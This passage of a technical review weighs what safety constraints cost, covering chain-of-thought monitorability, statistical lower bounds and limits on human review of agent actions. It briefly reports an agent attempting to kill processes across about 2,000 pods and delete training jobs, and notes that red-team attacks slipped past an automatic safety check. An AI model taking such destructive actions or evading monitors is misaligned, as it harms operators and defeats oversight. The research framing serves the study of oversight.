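| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 19.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 27.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the training recovers more than half of the lost monitorability and gives up about a fifth of the token savings. Sending a fifth of the questions to the original model and the rest to the shortened one would recover only about a fifth of the loss. On AIME, however, splitting questions between the two models would do slightly better than the training, recovering roughly 27.5% of the loss while giving up the same share of the savings.

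Anwar and colleagues report that their method made a model with shortened reasoning use more tokens, but maintained or improved its accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME. The final model still reasoned more briefly than the original model, though its reasoning was also less informative. The informativeness scores reflect a judge's opinion of the reasoning, not how often a monitor catches harmful behaviour. In separate experiments on models whose reasoning hadn't been shortened, the method did help monitors predict unsafe behaviour.

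### Capability gains that make monitoring harder

If better models are harder to monitor, a developer may have to give up more than tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect measures of this problem: how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, called controllability. An increase in either is a warning sign, though they call both measures imperfect.

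Researchers found that lower perplexity after pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Developers use all of these to improve their models. If a developer had to avoid them to keep reasoning readable, the monitorability tax would be the capability given up. Measuring it would mean comparing the best model that stays below some limit on unwritten reasoning with the best model trained without that limit.

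For pretraining, that tax could be very large. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. But this correlation among existing models doesn't show that every way of improving pretraining must strengthen that ability, so it doesn't establish a lower bound on the tax.

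Some training may improve both capability and monitorability. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable even when monitorability isn't rewarded. Training with longer contexts may limit this benefit even while performance keeps rising. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that controllability was somewhat higher in larger models but fell with more post-training and longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training.

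The tax may also change as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties that make monitoring possible in models it tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. To keep the same level of oversight on a newer model, a developer might therefore have to give up more than the fifth of token savings measured on GPT-OSS-120B.

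## Why the proofs and the measurements disagree

A lower bound and an experiment can give very different results for the same safety constraint without either being wrong. They may cover different problems, assume different prior knowledge or measure loss differently. Sharper bounds have removed some of these differences.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A minimax bound describes the hardest problem in a family, and the task a system faces may be much easier. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict permanently, but the image classes in CIFAR-10 are too far apart for that conflict to occur.

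However, deployed systems receive rare inputs that benchmarks seldom contain. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in 10,000 actions. A benchmark of 1,000 actions would miss this 90% of the time, but if the agent took 10,000 actions a day, it would happen about once a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such event inside the company. During a long session, the model tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

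Worst-case reasoning also suits deliberate attacks, because an attacker can study a system before choosing an input, as the opponent does in the minimax game. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past the same automatic check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, and an average over ordinary sessions wouldn't reveal the miss rate under attack.

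Hard families also rule out the generalization that neural networks rely on. For example, the mentor in the lower-bound proof by Plaut and colleagues follows no overall pattern. Assuming more structure can give a smaller lower bound, but that bound then holds only if the true environment belongs to the narrower class. We often can't check this for inputs unlike the training data, where a guarantee would be most useful.

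### Pretraining, constants and scores

Most of the proofs assume a learner given only the class of problems, while a pretrained network also has information from other data, as in the private ImageNet experiments. That information helps only if the other data resemble the new task, so a bound for pretrained systems has to include that information and allow for some of it to be wrong.

Proofs often establish how fast an error shrinks as the data grows, but not how large the error is. For a private mean, for example, the lower bound and the guarantee differ by a factor of about 200. If the constrained error shrinks more slowly than the unconstrained one, this uncertainty stops mattering once there is enough data. For a small problem, such as the two coins, we can also calculate the best achievable error directly.

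The theorems usually bound a different quantity from the one benchmarks measure. For example, nobody can convert the bound on the loss from private training into a bound on VaultGemma's test scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by proving bounds on the score itself, as with the KL floor.

### When safety has no exact definition

Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests have no exact definition of safety, so no theorem can bound how much capability their safety constraint removes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a language model to play three reviewers, who judged 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about people, but people also differ in how much risk they accept.

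A developer can still calculate how much capability a system loses under a narrower rule, such as a ban on certain commands. People have to judge separately whether the rule makes the system safe enough.

The system without the constraint may also be a bad baseline. As in the quantilizer example, a constraint that improves the true result can appear to make the system worse if researchers measure only estimated usefulness. Scoring both systems by what people actually want would fix this, but often nobody can measure that.

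### Bounds for one particular problem

An instance-dependent lower bound limits performance on the problem at hand instead of the hardest problem in the class. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the best-known example in 1985, for bandits. It covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds T, whatever the arms' rewards. As T grows, the regret of such an algorithm is at least about

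ln T × Σ Δᵢ/KL(arm i, best arm),

summed over the inferior arms, where Δᵢ is how much less arm i earns per round than the best arm.

To see why, suppose the algorithm tries an inferior arm n times and then abandons it. In a neighbouring problem, that arm is slightly better than all the others, but it gives the same results with probability about e^(−n·KL). The algorithm then abandons the best arm and loses a little in nearly every round. If n were only half of ln T/KL, this would happen with probability 1/√T, and the expected loss in the neighbouring problem would grow like √T. The condition on the algorithm rules that out, so n must be at least about ln T/KL.

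If two arms pay off 50% and 55% of the time, the instance-dependent lower bound is about 2,750 plays of the worse arm in a million rounds, which gives a regret of about 137. If they pay off 20% and 80% of the time, the bound is about 17 plays and a regret of 10. The minimax regret bound for two arms is of order 1,400 in both cases.

The bound can also show how much regret a constraint adds on a particular problem. Suppose the learner sees its rewards only through the faulty sensor that is wrong 25% of the time. The KL divergence between the 50% and 55% arms falls to a quarter of its original value, so the minimum regret rises from about 137 to about 550. Known algorithms match the Lai–Robbins bound in long runs, so the sensor adds about 410 to the lowest regret any algorithm can achieve.

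These bounds still depend on a class of problems. An algorithm that always plays the first arm has no regret when that arm is best, so the theorem has to exclude it by requiring good performance on other problems too. The bounds also describe the limit of long runs, and using them requires knowing how much the arms' reward distributions differ.

### Learners that choose their own data

A bandit learner decides which arms to try, so a proof has to account for how its choices affect the evidence it gets. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient for this purpose. It is the value of a one-round game that starts from a reference model, which is a guess at how the environment works:

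1. The learner chooses a probability for each possible decision.
2. An opponent chooses the true model from a known class. Under the learner's decisions, the data from this model must look similar to data from the reference model. Their average squared Hellinger distance, ½Σ(√P − √Q)², may be at most r².
3. The learner loses the difference between the best expected reward under the true model and what its own decisions earn.

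The coefficient is the smallest loss that the learner can guarantee when the reference model is as unfavourable as possible.

Suppose there are K arms, and each succeeds half the time in the reference model. Some arm gets at most 1/K of the learner's plays, however the learner divides them. The opponent can raise that arm's success probability by Δ, which changes the average squared Hellinger distance by at most about Δ²/(2K). If this distance can be at most r², the opponent can set Δ to about r√(2K), and the learner misses this gain in at least a fraction 1 − 1/K of its plays.

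Ignoring constants and logarithms, minimax regret over T rounds is at least about T times the coefficient at r = 1/√T. With ten arms and a million rounds, r is 0.001 and Δ is about 0.0045. The learner loses about 0.004 per round, or 4,000 in total, which matches the usual √(KT) up to a constant.

The same game also leads to an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, it estimates the model from the data so far, then chooses the probabilities that leave the opponent the least to gain. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the coefficient both limits how well any algorithm can perform and determines how much this one explores.

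The algorithm's guarantee doesn't match the lower bound because the algorithm also has to identify the true model. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) addresses other differences between the two bounds but does not resolve this one. The gap can be large. If rewards depend linearly on d features, coming within τ of the best decision takes on the order of d²/τ² rounds, but the coefficient accounts for only d/τ² of them, so with 100 features the lower bound is about 100 times too low.

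In *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, Chen and colleagues address this gap by extending Fano's method to learners that choose their own data. The classical method needs a hard family of problems in which no single answer is good for two of them. Decision problems often fail this condition because one decision can be nearly optimal in many environments.

They replace this condition with a probability, s. Draw a problem at random from the family, but generate the learner's data from a fixed reference distribution that has nothing to do with that problem. Then s is the chance that the learner still makes a good decision. If the learner succeeds with probability v on real data, the data processing inequality gives

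average KL(real data, reference data) ≥ KL(v, s),

where the right-hand side compares two coins with those chances of heads. If the real data differ too little from the reference data, the learner can't do much better than s. Different choices of divergence, hard family and reference distribution lead back to the methods of Le Cam, Assouad and Fano, and to the lower bound from the decision-estimation coefficient.

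The framework also gives a lower bound based on blind guessing. Let 1/N be the highest chance of a good decision that a learner can guarantee on every problem without seeing any data. If rewards have means between 0 and 1 and normal noise of variance 1, the learner needs at least ln N − 2 rounds to succeed more than half the time. With a million arms of which only one is good, this gives a minimum of 12 rounds, although finding the good arm by trial takes on the order of a million. The bound is weak here because it accounts only for the difficulty of identifying a good decision, not the difficulty of exploring. When the class of models contains every mixture of its members, Chen and colleagues combine this bound with the decision-estimation coefficient to determine the required number of rounds up to polynomial factors.

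The game could include a safety rule as a limit on the learner's decisions or on the data it sees. But someone would still have to specify a class of possible environments that contains the true one, and nobody knows how to do this for a language-model agent working on the open internet.

### Starting from a good prior

A Bayesian lower bound averages over problems instead of taking the worst one. A prior, which is a probability distribution over the problems, represents what the learner knows before it sees any data. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) extends Fano's inequality to any prior. In the form that Chen and colleagues derive,

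average loss ≥ τ × [1 − (I + 1)/log₂(1/s)].

Here I is the number of bits of information the data contain about the problem, and s is the highest probability that an answer chosen without data loses less than τ. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation* (2016) uses the same idea under the name "small ball probability". As the prior concentrates more on similar problems, s increases and the bound decreases.

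In a variant of the earlier example, pretraining has already ruled out most of the 1,024 equally likely candidates. The data still carry at most 4 bits, and a wrong answer still has a loss of 1. The right-hand column of the table uses a sharper inequality, I ≥ KL(1 − error, s) in bits.

| Candidates left by the prior | Lower bound on error from the formula | Sharper lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50% | 50% |
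| 64 | 17% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 10% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% |

Four bits of prior knowledge reduce the candidates from 1,024 to 64 and more than halve the bound. With 32 candidates, the simple formula no longer gives a positive bound on the error, but the sharper one still gives a bound of at least 10%.

Prior knowledge also lowers the bounds for bandits. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) proves a regret bound of order √(KT × H/log₂ K) for K arms and T rounds, where H is the learner's initial uncertainty, in bits, about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and no prior knowledge, H is 10 bits. A prior that reduces H to 2.5 bits halves the bound.

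Bayesian bounds assume that problems occur with the probabilities in the learner's prior. Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, drops this assumption. He weights each problem by how strongly the learner expects it, multiplies the learner's risk on the problem by that weight, and takes the largest product. Suppose the weights are at most 1 and no learner can keep the largest product below 0.05. A learner whose risk is below 0.05 on every problem with a weight of at least one half must then have a risk above 0.10 on some problem with a lower weight. Pretraining could likewise reduce errors on familiar tasks while errors on unfamiliar tasks stay above some minimum.

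### A floor for an agent with a limited reviewer

These tools can give a usable lower bound for an agent whose reviewers have time to check only 5% of its actions. Suppose the agent can sort its actions into three groups, with these invented figures.

| Group | Share of actions | Chance that an action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% |
| Unusual | 8% | 10% |
| Doubtful | 2% | 40% |

The loss is the share of actions still wrong after review, which is 2.5% if nothing is reviewed. We assume for now that reviewers correct every error they see. Reviewing an action removes an expected error equal to its chance of being wrong, so the best rule is to review the actions most likely to be wrong first. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a threshold rule of this kind is optimal in general, with a random choice among actions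 exactly at the threshold.

With a 5% limit, reviewers can check all the doubtful actions and three of the eight percentage points of unusual ones. This removes 1.1 points of error and leaves 1.4%. Reviewing everything would leave no errors, so the capability loss from the limit is exactly 1.4 points.

A safety rule might also allow at most 1% of actions to be wrong and require the agent to leave undone whatever it can't do within that limit. The agent then can't take the riskiest 9% of actions without review. Reviewers check some of these (5% of all actions), and the agent leaves the rest (4%) undone. The share of actions done correctly falls from 98.6% to 95%, a capability cost of 3.6 percentage points.

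Both figures depend on how well the agent can predict its own errors. A better warning signal might split the routine group further and lower the floor. Information theory gives a floor for any signal that carries at most a given number of bits, because by the data processing inequality, the agent's choice of whether to ask can't carry more information about an error than the signal does. The three groups carry 0.039 bits per action. With a 5% limit on review, any rule based on a signal with this much information sends at most about 56% of the errors to a reviewer. At least 1.1% of actions therefore stay wrong, which is close to the exact figure of 1.4% for these groups.

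### Learning when to ask

The error rates may be unknown at the start, and the agent gets feedback on an action only if someone reviews it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for a language model that gives each answer one of K confidence levels. They assign a penalty to each review instead of limiting the share of answers reviewed. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that, for a fixed review penalty, the best rule is to request a review when the chance of an error exceeds the review penalty divided by the error penalty. In the example, setting the review penalty at a tenth of the error penalty makes it optimal to review 5% of actions.

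Saketos and colleagues prove a bound of the Lai–Robbins type for this setting. The agent has to review some actions unnecessarily to learn that they don't need review. For the routine group, the bound is about 160 reviews in 100,000 actions, if reviews are immediate. Each review counts as 0.1 errors and prevents only 0.01, so the total loss is equivalent to about 15 errors. Their minimax bound gives only about 4, because its constant is loose. Both are far smaller than the 1,400 errors that remain even when the agent knows every rate. A proof for a strict limit on the share of actions reviewed might give somewhat different numbers.

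The KL-PBD algorithm matches the minimax bound up to logarithmic factors. For each confidence level, it uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. An algorithm that used the plain average could overestimate accuracy after a few lucky answers, stop requesting reviews, and never get the data needed to correct the estimate.

An agent could skip this learning by trusting the model's confidence from the start. Saketos and colleagues tested that approach, measuring confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, it did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On medical exam questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time.

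### What a developer would have to measure

Real reviewers miss many errors. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request for approval in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose each session in the example covers 1,000 actions, and reviewers catch 17% of errors in the first 50 actions they check and 5% after that. Sending only the most doubtful 50 leaves 2.31% of actions wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 in the order they arrive is slightly worse, leaving about 2.36%. Reviewing them all in the best order would leave 2.24%, so limiting review to 50 actions here adds at most 0.07 points to the error rate. Turan finds a similar pattern in a simulation, but that pattern follows from an assumed rate of fatigue.

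Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. A limit on human review doesn't restrict such a check, so the 1.4% floor doesn't apply to an agent that has one.

The table lists the parts of the floor and what a developer would need to measure for each.

| Part | In the example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Reviewers check at most 5% of actions | Nothing, since the developer sets the limit |
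| Loss | Share of actions still wrong after review | How often careful judges agree on what is wrong |
| Problem class | Independent actions from a fixed mix of three groups | The size of each group, and how it changes over time |
| Prior knowledge | The error rate in each group | Error rates in a random sample of all actions |
| Bound | At least 1.4% wrong with perfect reviewers | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
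| Matching method | Send the most doubtful actions first | How well the agent can tell the groups apart |

Whether the limit matters can depend on the choice of loss. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. If only irreversible errors counted and the agent could recognise these actions, reviewers could check all of them within the 5% limit. However, a model classified the actions without access to their full context.

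A developer needs at least about 2,600 human labels on average to tell an error rate of 1.4% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the cost of such a test when a cheap AI judge can replace some of the human labels. The paper's method matches the bound to first order when the permitted chance of a mistake is very small. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI judge, whichever was cheaper.

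*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how many errors reviewers catch by adding known failures to the stream of requests while reviewers handle their normal workload.

The amount of information the agent has about its own errors is harder to measure. A trained predictor can show that the agent's inputs contain at least a certain number of bits about its errors, but proving the floor requires an upper limit on that information, and a better predictor might always find more. A developer can therefore establish a floor for a particular warning signal, but not for every signal a future agent might learn to use.
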